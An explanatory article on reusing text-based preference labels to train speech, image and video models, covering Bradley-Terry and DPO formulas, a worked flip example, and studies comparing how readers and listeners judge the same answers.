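# Transferring preference labels from text to speech, images and video

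## What it means to carry a preference label into another medium

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt a judge liked better. Developers train chatbots and other AI models on many of these labels so that the models produce more of what people choose. Most existing labels come from judges who read text. Models that generate speech, images or video need preference data too, and their developers often convert pairs of written responses into the new medium and keep the old labels.

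A *preference pair* consists of two responses to one prompt and a label that marks the preferred one. *Rendering* means turning a text into another medium, such as synthetic speech, a generated image or a typeset page. A *transferred label* is a judgment of two texts that a developer reuses for their rendered versions, while a *native label* comes from people or models that judged the rendered versions themselves. The *flip rate* of a dataset is the share of its pairs whose transferred label is the reverse of the native one.

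Suppose someone asks an assistant how to descale a kettle. Answer A is eight sentences long, gives the ratio of vinegar to water for three sizes of kettle in a table, and warns about steam. Answer B is two sentences long and tells the user to boil equal parts of vinegar and water, then rinse. A reader prefers A. A developer building a voice assistant then converts both answers to audio with text-to-speech (TTS) software, which reads text aloud in a synthetic voice, and stores the recordings with the note "A is better", though nobody has listened to them. The reader's choice is some evidence of what a listener would choose, but how much evidence depends on how converting the answers to speech changed them.

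### From a label to a trained model

The best-known use of preference pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) divides it into three phases. First, the developer fine-tunes a language model on good example answers. The model then produces pairs of answers, people mark the one they prefer, and the developer uses their choices to train a reward model, a second model that gives any single answer a numerical score. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned version.

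The reward model has to output a number, although the data hold only choices. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $A$ and $B$ are the two responses, and $P(A \succ B \mid x)$ is the probability that a judge prefers A to B. Each response $y$ has a score $r(x,y)$. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $e$ is the base of natural logarithms, maps any number $z$ to a value between 0 and 1. It converts the difference between the two scores into the probability that A is preferred. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training picks the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Because only the difference between scores matters, adding the same constant to every score leaves each probability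 unchanged (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

Lambert also stresses that the chosen answer is only better than the alternative, and may itself be wrong. A bare label doesn't show how much better the reader found it. A near tie therefore looks the same in the dataset as a clear preference, but the near tie is the one that a small change of medium can overturn.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does without the separate reward model. The developer trains on the pairs directly, by minimising this loss:

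$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in\mathcal{D}} \ln \sigma\big(h(x,y_w) - h(x,y_l)\big), \qquad h(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\ln \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset, $N$ is the number of pairs in it, and $\ln$ is the natural logarithm. The preferred response is $y_w$ and the rejected one is $y_l$. The model in training, with parameters $\theta$, assigns probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ to response $y$ after prompt $x$. A frozen reference copy, usually the model before this stage of training, assigns it probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. The positive number $\beta$ controls how closely training keeps the model to that copy. The function $h(x,y)$ measures how far training has raised the probability of $y$ above its probability under the copy. It serves as the Bradley-Terry score, so a lower loss means a wider gap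 between the two responses' scores in favour of the preferred one.

Nothing in this formula is specific to words. If the model produces speech, $y_w$ is a whole recording, coded as a sequence of small units of sound, and the label "A is better" applies to all of it, including the pauses and the voice. A flipped label swaps $y_w$ and $y_l$, so the update pushes the model towards the worse output, and this push is strongest where the model already ranked the pair correctly.

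In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model supplies the preference labels instead of a person. Lambert traces the term to Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method in which a language model picks the better of two completions based on a written principle. He estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs about $1, sometimes more than $10, and an AI label less than one cent. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are less noisy but more biased. The transfer problem remains with AI labels, because a language model that compares two transcripts produces text labels, just as a human reader does.

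### Why developers reuse text labels

Preference pairs are far more plentiful for text than for other media. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) gathered 40 million text pairs, drawing on more than 40 public sources, and trained its reward models on a curated 26 million. *Preference-Based Learning in Audio Applications* (Broukhim, Shen et al., 2025) screened about 500 papers and found only 30 that applied preference learning to audio. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan et al., 2025), which set out to build a reward model for every medium, assembled roughly 317,000 training pairs. About 12,000 of these compared generated videos, and none of the component datasets it lists compared generated sound.

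Listening is also slow. Song, Lian and colleagues (2026), who train reward models for synthetic speech in *REAL*, call large listening tests "costly and slow". For the harder of their two test sets, they had ten annotators judge every pair and kept only the 207 pairs on which at least seven agreed. Cho, Jedema and colleagues (2024) collected more for *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models*, having listeners label 20,000 pairs, but a developer who wants millions of labeled pairs will find it hard to pay for them.

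Running two written answers through a speech synthesiser and keeping their preference label takes much less work than collecting new judgments from listeners. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, describe it as the standard way to make speech preference data. Their participants spent an average of 136 seconds comparing two spoken answers, against 79 seconds for written ones, and good agreement required about nine raters, so a single spoken pair takes about twenty minutes of listeners' time in total. Reusing the text label assumes that listeners will prefer the same answer as readers, but in the same experiment the two groups picked the same winner on only 53 of 100 prompts.

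### Four ways the label can fail

To see where the assumption can break, it helps to take a judgment apart. Let $\Delta_k$ be A's score on some attribute $k$, such as correctness or brevity, minus B's score on the same attribute. Then write the reader's overall judgment as a weighted sum:

$$D_{\text{read}} = \sum_k w_k \Delta_k$$

The weight $w_k$ measures how much the reader cares about attribute $k$. In the Bradley-Terry formula, $D_{\text{read}}$ replaces the score difference, so the reader is more likely to choose A whenever $D_{\text{read}}$ is positive.

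Sums of this kind can predict people's choices, even though people do not literally add up scores, and researchers already use them as reward models. In *Ready to Speak*, Thonet, Rozen and Besacier (2026) had a language model score each response on 40 attributes and fitted one weight per attribute with a Bradley-Terry objective. With 100 training pairs, the sum picked the intended answer in 98% of held-out pairs on one dataset and 91% on another. Those pairs were easy because each contrasted a text fit for reading aloud with one that was not. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) describes a model that uses the same attributes for everyone but different weights for each person. The weights can also differ by medium, with one set for reading and another for listening.

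Rendering changes more than the weights, however. For the rendered pair, the sum becomes:

$$D_{\text{new}} = \sum_k w'_k \Delta'_k + \big[q(s_A) - q(s_B)\big] + \big[f(A,s_A) - f(B,s_B)\big]$$

$\Delta'_k$ is the difference on attribute $k$ that remains after rendering, and $w'_k$ is the weight that a listener or viewer gives it. The developer rendered A and B in the voices or picture styles $s_A$ and $s_B$. $q(s)$ is how much the judge likes voice or style $s$ for its own sake, and $f(y,s)$ is how well $s$ suits the text $y$. The transferred label is right when $D_{\text{read}}$ and $D_{\text{new}}$ have the same sign. Four things can make $D_{\text{read}}$ and $D_{\text{new}}$ differ.

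**Lost content.** A synthesiser turns the table in answer A into a string of sizes and ratios with no columns, and the listener cannot glance back at it. A loses part of its lead on detail, so $\Delta'_k$ is smaller than $\Delta_k$. Cho and colleagues observe that models trained on text preferences tend to give long answers with bullet lists and parentheses that a voice cannot pronounce. Thonet and colleagues add symbols, abbreviations, raw web addresses and compact numbers to the list of problems. They estimate the damage by having a synthesiser read the text and a speech recogniser transcribe the recording, then counting the errors against the original. The label may no longer hold when the damage falls more on one answer than the other, as it does here because B never had a table.

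Even when speech conveys every word of an answer, listeners may care about different qualities than readers do. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) reports fitted weights that favour clear, distinct sections in one public set of text preferences and greater length and detail in another. Sections are hard to hear, and a listener cannot skim a long answer. When Cho and colleagues had annotators rate the same GPT-4 answers as text and as speech, the ratings for relevance, helpfulness and correctness barely changed. The rating for suitable length fell from 1.70 for text to 1.44 for speech, on a scale that ends at 2, mostly because listeners found the answers too long. These ratings don't measure weights, but the drop is what one would expect if brevity mattered more to listeners.

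Moving to another medium adds attributes that a text label cannot cover, such as a speaker's voice. Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls*, found that listeners tended to favour faster speech and fewer pauses between clauses. When asked whom they would rather talk to, listeners also favoured more variation in pitch. If the developer gives A and B different voices, these preferences can decide the comparison regardless of the words. The same can happen with images if one description becomes a photograph and the other a cartoon.

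The obvious remedy is to use one voice for both answers. Setting $s_A = s_B = s$ makes the first bracket $q(s) - q(s)$, which is zero. The voice cancels, just as a constant added to both scores does in the Bradley-Terry formula. A listener who strongly dislikes the voice may still rank the two answers as before.

The second bracket does not vanish when both texts are read in one voice. It becomes $f(A,s) - f(B,s)$, which is zero only if the voice suits both texts equally well. A slow, patient voice is right for A's instructions but can make B's two breezy sentences sound condescending. Similarly, a watercolour style may suit a description of a harbour and ruin one of a wiring diagram. The harder test set of Song and colleagues shows that listeners respond to how well the delivery fits the text. Its recordings contained very few wrong words (a speech recogniser's error rate was 1.27% of characters),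 but they differed in whether pauses followed the sense, emphasis fell on informative words, and tone and emotion suited the text. The match between text and delivery varies within those pairs, which use the same text with different synthesisers, and also within a transferred pair, which uses different texts in the same voice.

The listening weights can still change when both answers are read in the same voice. A very fast voice may make detail harder to follow in both answers, which lowers the weight on detail and puts the more detailed answer at a disadvantage.

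### A worked example

The numbers below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. Answer A is slightly more correct than answer B, much more detailed and considerably less brief. The reader cares equally about correctness and detail, and little about brevity. The listener cares as much about correctness as the reader does, but less about detail and far more about brevity.

| Attribute | A minus B | Reading weight | Contribution when read | Listening weight | Contribution when heard |
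|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | +0.2 | 1 | +0.20 | 1 | +0.20 |
| Detail | +0.6 | 1 | +0.60 | 0.3 | +0.18 |
| Brevity | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.10 | 1 | −0.50 |
| **Sum** | | | **+0.70** | | **−0.12** |

The sum changes sign, so the label flips, although the synthesiser lost no content and both answers had the same voice. Correctness favours A by the same amount in both columns, so the label would not have changed if the answers had differed only in correctness. The flip comes entirely from detail and brevity. It is narrow, because A would still have been preferred if the listening weight on detail had been above 0.5 instead of 0.3.

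The Bradley-Terry formula converts the sums into probabilities, with a reader picking A about 67% of the time and a listener about 47%. If a developer checked this pair with a single listener, there would therefore be almost an even chance that the listener would agree with the old label.

Now suppose the voice suits A better, which adds 0.3 to the listener's sum. The sum rises from −0.12 to +0.18, and A wins again with a probability of about 54%. The transferred label now matches the native one, so the pair does not count towards the flip rate. But the listener chooses A because of the voice, whereas the reader chose it for its detail. A reward model trained on many such pairs could learn to favour long spoken answers that listeners would not have wanted without the voice's advantage. If the developer later switches to a voice that suits both texts equally, the sum falls back to −0.12 and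 the label is wrong again.

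## The same answers read and heard: a direct test

The worked example used invented numbers, but Broukhim and colleagues collected real ratings for *Same Words, Different Judgments*. They randomly assigned people to either read or listen to the same pairs of answers. If the two groups preferred different answers, the cause was either the medium or chance differences between the raters.

### How the experiment worked

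The answers came from PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,500 people chatted with 21 language models and rated the replies on a slider from 1 to 100. Some chats were steered towards controversial subjects, so the researchers used only the 3,113 unguided ones. They drew 100 prompts at random from these, each with two answers. A quarter of the prompts came from the 10% of conversations whose answers differed most in length (by at least 449 characters). The researchers removed anything offensive or distressing.

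The researchers used Kokoro, an open-source TTS model, to convert all 200 answers to speech in one neutral female voice. They then checked every clip by ear and replaced those with glitches or mispronunciations. This check makes the test more favorable to transferred labels than ordinary practice, where a developer who converts a million pairs cannot listen to them all.

The researchers recruited 106 people in the United States through Prolific, a site that supplies paid study participants. They kept the 94 who passed an attention check, 48 of them readers and 46 listeners. Each person judged answers to about 20 prompts, either all as text or all as speech, so no listener had already read the answers. Everyone read the earlier turns of the conversation, then read or heard the two answers one after the other. Listeners had to play each clip to the end once before replaying it. Participants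 rated each answer from 1 to 100 on a slider that hid the number, then chose A, B or a tie. Each answer received about nine ratings in each medium.

### How well raters agree within one medium

Comparing readers with listeners makes little sense if listeners cannot agree among themselves. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between the answers. For the average of $k$ raters it is:

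$$\text{ICC}_k = \frac{V_{\text{answer}}}{V_{\text{answer}} + (V_{\text{rater}} + V_{\text{rest}})/k}$$

$V_{\text{answer}}$ is the variance between answers. $V_{\text{rater}}$ is the variance from some people rating everything higher than others do, and $V_{\text{rest}}$ is the remaining variance, from sources such as personal taste in particular answers. The coefficient is 1 if ratings depend only on the answer and 0 if they don't depend on it at all. Averaging over more raters shrinks $V_{\text{rater}}$ and $V_{\text{rest}}$ but not $V_{\text{answer}}$, so the coefficient rises with $k$.

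The coefficient was 0.31 for a single listener and 0.24 for a single reader, both poor by the usual standards. With an average of 9.2 listeners per answer, the formula gives $0.312/(0.312 + 0.688/9.2)$, or about 0.81, which counts as good. For readers it was 0.74, just short of good. Three or four raters were enough for moderate reliability in either medium. The difference between the media could easily be chance (p = 0.12), so this test gives no sign that people judge less consistently when listening than when reading.

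However, a high ICC does not guarantee a stable preference label, because the ICC describes ratings of single answers across all 100 prompts, whereas a label depends on the difference between two answers to the same prompt. Raters can agree that the answers about fishing were better than the answers about tax and still disagree about which fishing answer was best. On a subset of 30 prompts, the researchers repeatedly divided each group's raters into two random halves and compared the winner each half chose. On average, the halves agreed on 56% of prompts among listeners and 54% among readers.

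### Which winners changed

The researchers averaged each group's ratings and took the answer with the higher average as that group's winner. Readers and listeners had the same winner on 53 of the 100 prompts, as noted earlier, where coin tosses would have given about 50.

Some of the other 47 reversals must be due to rater noise rather than the medium. Halves of the same panel agreed only slightly more often than the read and heard labels did, although those halves were smaller panels and the 30 prompts were harder than average to rate consistently.

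Agreement rose when the researchers kept only prompts on which both groups had a clear preference, and it kept rising as they required a wider gap between the two average ratings, though fewer prompts qualified. When they also counted a tie in one medium and a clear winner in the other as a disagreement, agreement fell at first and recovered only once the required gap reached about ten points. Pairs with a wide margin therefore seem safer to transfer, but the researchers required that margin in both media. A developer who has only text ratings can discard the pairs that readers found close, but can't identify those that listeners would find close.

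The ratings themselves give better evidence that the medium matters. The researchers fitted a model to the gap between the two ratings that each person gave. Written out, it has this form:

$$g_{ij} = c + a_j + b_i + (\delta + v_j)\,m_i + e_{ij}$$

Here $g_{ij}$ is rater $i$'s score for one answer to prompt $j$ minus their score for the other, and $m_i$ is 1 for raters in one medium and 0 for raters in the other. The constant $c$ is a baseline gap, $a_j$ and $b_i$ are the prompt's and rater's departures from it, and $e_{ij}$ is leftover noise. The medium shifts the gap by $\delta$ on average, and by a further $v_j$ on prompt $j$.

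The average shift $\delta$ was 1.7 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. If the numbering of the two answers is arbitrary, large shifts in opposite directions will cancel, so an average near zero does not show that the individual shifts are small. The standard deviation of $v_j$ was 12.9 points, and including $v_j$ improved the model's fit by far more than chance would (p < 0.001). If the shifts follow a bell curve, moving from text to speech changes the gap by more than 13 points, in either direction, on about a third of prompts.

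Forty of the 100 prompts depended on the previous turn to make sense, like a request to "make it shorter". On these the winner changed 68% of the time, against 35% for prompts that stood on their own. Broukhim and colleagues suggest that the medium may affect how much people care whether an answer follows on from the conversation. Another possible explanation is that listeners read the earlier turns and then had to connect them to a spoken answer. Raters may also agree less about follow-up answers in any medium, which would produce more reversals by chance.

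The researchers also had language models sort the prompts by type. The winner changed on 83% of follow-up requests and 60% of requests for opinions or advice, but on only 36% of factual questions. Most of these groups are small (only 12 prompts were follow-up requests), and type did not significantly predict how much the ratings changed between reading and listening. The difference in length between the two answers was a better predictor, though it explained only about 5% of the variation.

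### What readers and listeners rewarded

The largest disagreement came from a request to "talk about an interesting fact about fishes". Answer A gave three facts in some detail and answer B gave one. Readers preferred A by 82 to 48. Listeners preferred B by 91 to 58, and one complained that A had strayed from the request by giving three facts when the user asked for one. The recording included every word of the text. Readers took the extra facts as a sign of thoroughness, but listeners had to sit through them.

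Another prompt asked for a six-month storyline for professional wrestling. One answer told the better story but crowned its champion after three months and broke off in the middle. Readers rated it lower than the other answer, 45 to 73, but listeners rated it higher, 90 to 73. Listeners noticed the break but seem to have minded the incomplete plan less, perhaps because a six-month structure is hard to follow through 72 seconds of narration.

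In a third case, a user wanted something light to watch, and one of the two answers made a recommendation and then went on to invent more of the conversation. Readers skipped the invented part and rated the two answers almost equally (68 against 66), but listeners could not skip it and rated that answer 34 and the other 75.

These three cases had the largest shifts of the hundred, so they don't show how common such shifts are. Broukhim and colleagues hypothesise from them that people prefer content they can check when reading and content they experience when listening. In 658 written explanations of people's choices, listeners were more likely to use the words "user" and "help", and readers were more likely to use "detail", which is broadly consistent with the hypothesis.

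On average, both readers and listeners rated longer answers higher, although the fish example might suggest that listeners prefer short ones. Length raised readers' ratings about 40% more than it raised listeners', a difference that only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.045). In the weighted sum above, listening lowered the weight on length but left it positive. A developer who always preferred the shorter spoken answer because of this result would therefore overcorrect.

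Listeners also rated the two answers closer together. When readers named a winner, their ratings of the two answers differed by 41.7 points on average, with a median of 34. When listeners named one, the mean difference was 27.9 points and the median 20. This matters to developers who convert ratings into preference labels and treat any gap below a cut-off as a tie. A 30-point cut-off would turn more than half of the listeners' stated preferences into ties, but fewer than half of the readers'. Broukhim and colleagues recommend setting the cut-off separately for each medium, or keeping the ratings instead of converting them to labels.

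Although every clip used the same voice, listeners still gave higher scores to responses they thought sounded better. They rated audio quality on a separate slider, and a clip rated one standard deviation higher on audio quality scored 7.8 points higher for the response itself. Smoother delivery may have made the content seem better, or listeners who liked an answer may have rated its sound more generously. Correcting for perceived audio quality barely changed the effect of length.

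Whichever answer came second gained about 2.6 points, in both text and speech. A developer can show two written answers side by side, but a listener has to hear them one after the other. Anyone who collects native labels for speech therefore has to vary the order, or an answer's position will affect its label.

### Other voices and a spoken conversation

A flat voice might make all answers sound alike, which would explain why listeners distinguished between them less. To test this, the researchers re-recorded 30 of the prompts in three more voices and recruited 48 new listeners. They measured expressiveness by how much the pitch varied, which the first numerical column below gives relative to the original voice. The last column gives the estimated effect of length on ratings and is useful only for comparing rows.

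| Condition | Pitch variation | Words per minute | Mean gap when raters named a winner | Effect of length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | – | – | 41.4 | 5.3 |
| Original voice (Kokoro, female) | 1.00 | 158 | 29.3 | 4.7 |
| Kokoro, male | 1.47 | 144 | 28.1 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-TTS, female | 1.08 | 131 | 26.1 | 3.0 |
| Chatterbox | 1.90 | 200 | 36.7 | 6.7 |

With Chatterbox, the most expressive voice, the gap between listeners and readers was about 61% smaller than with the original voice. The other two voices did not narrow the gap, even though the male Kokoro voice varied its pitch 50% more than the original. Expressiveness may explain part of the narrower gap, but the evidence is weak. The difference between Chatterbox and the original voice was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Chatterbox also came from a different developer and spoke much faster.

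The effect of length also differed between voices (p = 0.003). It was weakest for the two slow voices and strongest for the fast one. One would expect this if listeners mind how long an answer takes rather than how many words it contains, but four voices are far too few to establish that. If the pattern is real, a developer could change which answer listeners prefer by speeding up the synthesiser.

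A further test replaced the written conversation history with a spoken one on another set of 30 prompts. In this test, 22 listeners heard a single voice read both sides of the conversation, and 23 heard separate voices for the user and the assistant. Everyone heard the answers in the original voice. With two voices, listeners' gaps averaged 29.1 points, close to the 31.9 of readers on the same prompts. With one voice, the average was 16.5.

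Part of that contrast is probably an artefact. Ten of the 22 people in the single-voice group hardly moved their sliders, which made their gaps small. The slower and perhaps more careful half of the group had an average gap of 19.6, close to the 19.0 for listeners who had read the history. The two-voice group still had wider gaps than those listeners, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.053).

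Broukhim and colleagues conclude that the narrower gap comes partly from uniform-sounding speech and partly from listening itself. This result concerns how strongly people express a preference. An expressive voice could widen listeners' gaps to match readers' while the two groups still preferred different answers.

### AI models as raters

Nine human raters per answer are expensive, so the researchers also tested whether models could replace them. They collected ten ratings per prompt in each medium from GPT-4o, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.5 Omni Flash. For speech, the models processed the recordings directly rather than transcripts (in GPT-4o's case, through a separate audio version).

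All three models rated answers more like people did on speech than on text. Their average rating of a spoken answer was 12 to 14 points away from the listeners' average, compared with 14 to 20 points for written answers. Their spoken ratings also had a correlation of about 0.7 with the listeners' ratings. This is encouraging for anyone who wants native labels at low cost, but an error of 12 points on each answer is large when the median gap between the two answers in a pair is 20, so a model that scores single clips fairly well can still pick the wrong one from a close pair.

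The models were more useful for finding close pairs. When an AI rater gave two answers very different scores, people agreed more with one another. In the fifth of prompts where the AI scores differed most, a single human rating matched the full panel's winner 76% of the time for speech and 78% for text. In the fifth where they differed least, it matched only 52% and 49% of the time, which is no better than guessing. The researchers propose using two human raters where the AI scores are far apart and three elsewhere, which cuts the cost of rating the easy prompts by a third. Two or three raters is still well below the nine needed according to the ICC, so the rule suits large datasets, where individual errors average out, better than test sets.

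### How far the result reaches

All the evidence on winners comes from 100 prompts, none of which involved code. The researchers left out refusals and harmful requests, so the study provides no evidence about safety labels. Nearly all the raters were native English speakers living in the United States. Less fluent listeners might well lose more when they cannot reread a sentence.

The language models had also written the answers for people to read. This limits how far the findings apply to speech in general, since a good spoken answer would be shorter and plainer. But the study is well suited to testing label transfer, because developers who reuse text labels for speech also rely on judgments of answers written to be read.

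Related experiments can help show whether readers and listeners differ only with chatbots and synthetic voices. Sharma, Shon and colleagues (2024), in *Speech vs. Transcript*, had professional annotators summarise 1,002 two-minute extracts from radio interviews. For each extract, two annotators wrote summaries after listening and two others worked from an accurate transcript. The listeners' summaries averaged 57 words and the readers' 79. Listeners also included fewer of the names, places and other specific items in the original, and their summaries were more alike. They seem to have kept the main points and dropped the details, as one would expect of people who cannot reread.

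A separate group of 15 people compared the two kinds of summary for 30 of the extracts. They judged the transcript-based summary more representative 49% of the time, the speech-based one 21% of the time, and the two equal the rest of the time. These judges could read the transcript, so they could reward details that the listeners had left out. Someone who had only heard the interview might have judged differently, and Sharma and colleagues warn that their text-based measures may be biased against summaries made from speech. The listeners' summaries scored slightly higher on an automatic measure of factual faithfulness, but the human judges and ChatGPT both tended to favor the transcript-based ones.

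### One message read, heard or watched

Psychologists have compared media in this way for decades, mostly to find out which persuades best. Chaiken (1975), in *An information-processing analysis of the effects of communication modality on opinion change*, used a message of about 955 words that took a company's side in a dispute over an unpaid Christmas bonus. She wrote an easy version, with sentences of about 20 words, and a difficult one that made the same arguments in rarer words and sentences of about 30 words. Roughly 250 students read, heard or watched one version for seven minutes and then gave their opinion on a 15-point scale. The table shows how far their average opinion moved towards the company's side, compared with students who received no message.

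| Version | Read | Heard | Watched on video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2.94 | 3.75 | 4.78 |
| Difficult | 4.73 | 2.32 | 3.02 |

If the more persuasive version counts as the preferred one, the difficult version wins on paper and the easy version wins in both spoken media, so a label transferred from paper to sound would be wrong. The differences within each medium were too small to be conclusive on their own, but the interaction between medium and difficulty was statistically significant (p < 0.001). Students who received the difficult version also remembered fewer of its arguments. Chaiken argues that reading gives people a better chance to take in a hard message, while a speaker makes them readier to accept one they have understood. Her result concerns persuasion rather than preference, but it shows that the wording of a text can determine which medium suits it.

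In other experiments, people rated speakers higher when they heard them than when they read their words. Schroeder and Epley (2015), in *The Sound of Intellect*, recorded 18 business students explaining why an employer should hire them. Visitors to a Chicago museum watched one of the pitches, listened to it or read its transcript. On a scale from −5 to 5, listeners rated the candidates' intellect at 0.91, while readers rated it at −0.70. Listeners also said they would be more likely to hire the candidate than readers did. Adding video to the sound made no measurable difference.

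That comparison removed the voice from speech. The same researchers also added a voice to text, which is closer to what a developer does with TTS. They had four actors read out pitches that the students had written, and listeners again rated the candidates as more intelligent than people who read the text did. The effect also appeared when ordinary museum visitors read the pitches aloud, so it does not depend on trained voices. It may depend on lively delivery, because in earlier work that Schroeder and Epley describe, speakers who sounded monotonous because they put little feeling into the words seemed less thoughtful than speakers who read naturally.

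If hearing the answers raised every rating by the same amount, the increase would cancel out of a preference label, as the effect of a shared voice does. Broukhim and colleagues found something like this, with listeners rating the answers about 7 points higher than the original PRISM users had, while readers matched those users almost exactly. Schroeder and Epley had each person judge a single candidate, so their results cannot show whether hearing the pitches would have changed an employer's ranking of the candidates.

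Listening may also affect how well people notice mistakes. In *Listening Speaks to Our Intuition While Reading Promotes Analytic Thought*, Geipel and Keysar asked people trick questions, such as how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. (In the Bible story it was Noah.) Participants spotted the false premise in 53% of the questions they read and 43% of those they heard. They did equally well in both media on ordinary trivia questions, so poor hearing or a weaker memory for speech probably doesn't explain the difference. On riddles with a tempting wrong answer, readers got 35% right and listeners 25%. A Mandarin version with participants in Beijing gave a similar result. In the trick-question experiment, where everyone both read and listened, the effect appeared only among people who listened first, perhaps because reading first had put the others on their guard.

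The worked example in the previous section assumed that readers and listeners care equally about correctness. Even if they do, the experiments of Geipel and Keysar suggest that a plausible-sounding error could count less against an answer when people hear it than when they read it. The two labels would then differ, with the reader's favouring the accurate answer. A developer who wants a truthful voice assistant has good reason to keep the transferred label for such a pair, even though it wrongly predicts the listener's choice.

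## Labels collected from listeners instead of readers

A developer can avoid transferring labels by collecting them from listeners. Cho and colleagues made the first large attempt at this in 2024. After their survey of read and heard answers, mentioned earlier, they had listeners compare 20,000 pairs of spoken answers and trained two language models on the choices.

### A survey of single answers

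The researchers took Dolly-15K, a public collection of requests and answers written by people, and removed requests that nobody would make aloud, such as those for code. They then drew 80 prompts from the rest for the survey. GPT-4 answered the prompts and Amazon's Polly synthesiser read the answers out. Three people rated each answer in each medium on six criteria, with 2 as the top score. Every rater did a reading task and a listening task, in random order.

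| Criterion | Read | Heard |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| Helpfulness | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| Correctness | 1.97 | 1.99 |
| Informativeness | 1.72 | 1.59 |
| Length | 1.70 | 1.44 |
| Ease of understanding | 1.84 | 1.77 |

Only the drops in the last three criteria are statistically significant. An answer could lose marks for saying too little or too much, but saying too much accounted for 87.5% of the low informativeness scores and 90% of the low length scores.

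These figures suggest that a text label will also hold for speech if it depends on relevance, helpfulness or correctness, but the evidence is limited because the first three averages are so close to the maximum of 2. With 240 ratings per medium, an average of 1.97 for correctness means that readers took off only about seven points in total. GPT-4 had made almost no mistakes. The survey would still have shown a sharp fall in listeners' ratings, but with so few mistakes it could hardly have shown whether listeners overlook errors that readers catch, as Geipel and Keysar's trick questions suggest they do.

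Stable averages are also compatible with Broukhim and colleagues' finding that readers and listeners picked different winners on almost half of the prompts. The survey collected ratings for only one answer per prompt. When two answers are both correct, the correctness difference $\Delta_k$ in the weighted sum is zero, so correctness cannot affect the choice, however much people care about it.

Suppose two answers each score 2 for relevance, helpfulness and correctness with both readers and listeners. Readers give the fuller answer 2 for informativeness and the shorter one 1, and don't mind the length of either. Listeners find the fuller answer too long and too dense, so they give it 1 for both length and informativeness, and give the shorter answer 2 for both. The preferred answer changes even though the other three scores stay the same. Unlike reversals caused by rater noise, this one would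 persist even with unlimited raters.

### Twenty thousand pairs labelled by ear

To get varied answers for the preference dataset, SpeechPref, Cho and colleagues combined three models (Falcon 7B Instruct, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) with three settings of temperature, which controls how random the wording is, and four sets of instructions. The simplest instructions told the model only that it was a helpful voice assistant. The most detailed asked for simple words, no lists or parentheses, and just the first few steps of any long procedure. With the answer already in Dolly-15K, this gave 37 sources of answers and 666 possible pairs of sources.

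The labels came from 71 people in English-speaking countries, who heard the prompt and both answers in full and never saw the text. The order of the answers was random. Annotators marked one answer as negligibly better, slightly better, better or significantly better, and gave a reason. The labels therefore give some indication of how strong each preference was, though the researchers treated "negligibly better" as a tie in their evaluations.

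Before joining the main task, each annotator made ten trial comparisons that the researchers had also labelled. Those who agreed well with the researchers moved on to the main task, and the others got feedback and tried ten more. The instructions asked which answer was more suitable for a voice assistant such as Siri or Alexa, and the researchers added a list of possible criteria after some people found the question too open. The labels in SpeechPref therefore reflect a trained panel's view of what suits a voice assistant, which may differ from what an untrained user would enjoy.

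Thonet and colleagues object that its labels mix helpfulness with suitability for speech, so one cannot tell which of the two decided the preference in a pair. This makes it hard to work out why a label changed. The mixing matters less for training a voice assistant, since users want answers that are both useful and easy to follow.

A larger gap is that Cho and colleagues did not have readers label the same pairs, so SpeechPref has no flip rate. Its results also can't show that labels from readers would have trained a worse model, because many pairs compared a rambling answer full of symbols with a short, plain one, and a reader might often have chosen the same answer as a listener.

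### What the labels taught the models

The researchers trained two open models, Falcon 7B and OLMo 7B, and compared training with prompting. One prompt gave detailed instructions for writing speech, based on advice from radio journalists, and another added a few sample answers. They also combined DPO with the longer prompt. Listeners compared the outputs on 60 new prompts.

Every variant beat its base model, by between 13.5 and 56.7 percentage points. The combination did best overall, and Cho and colleagues report that listeners preferred it to the base model or called a tie in 76.2% of comparisons. It led the longer prompt alone by 19.2 points for OLMo and 10 for Falcon. Those two margins are the best measure of what the listeners' labels added to prompting, but with 60 prompts, a 10-point lead could well be due to chance.

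The table gives three automatic measures. Reading ease is the Flesch score, which rises with shorter words and sentences. The reward score comes from a separate reward model trained on SpeechPref.

| Variant | OLMo: words | Reading ease | Reward score | Falcon: words | Reading ease | Reward score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 211.1 | 51.1 | −0.38 | 44.7 | 49.7 | 0.41 |
| Instructions | 141.4 | 53.6 | 0.03 | 40.2 | 68.9 | 0.76 |
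| Instructions and samples | 109.5 | 49.0 | 0.31 | 47.8 | 61.5 | 0.86 |
| DPO | 174.8 | 50.9 | −0.09 | 41.5 | 65.4 | 0.87 |
| DPO, instructions and samples | 95.9 | 51.6 | 0.58 | 50.8 | 69.5 | 1.42 |

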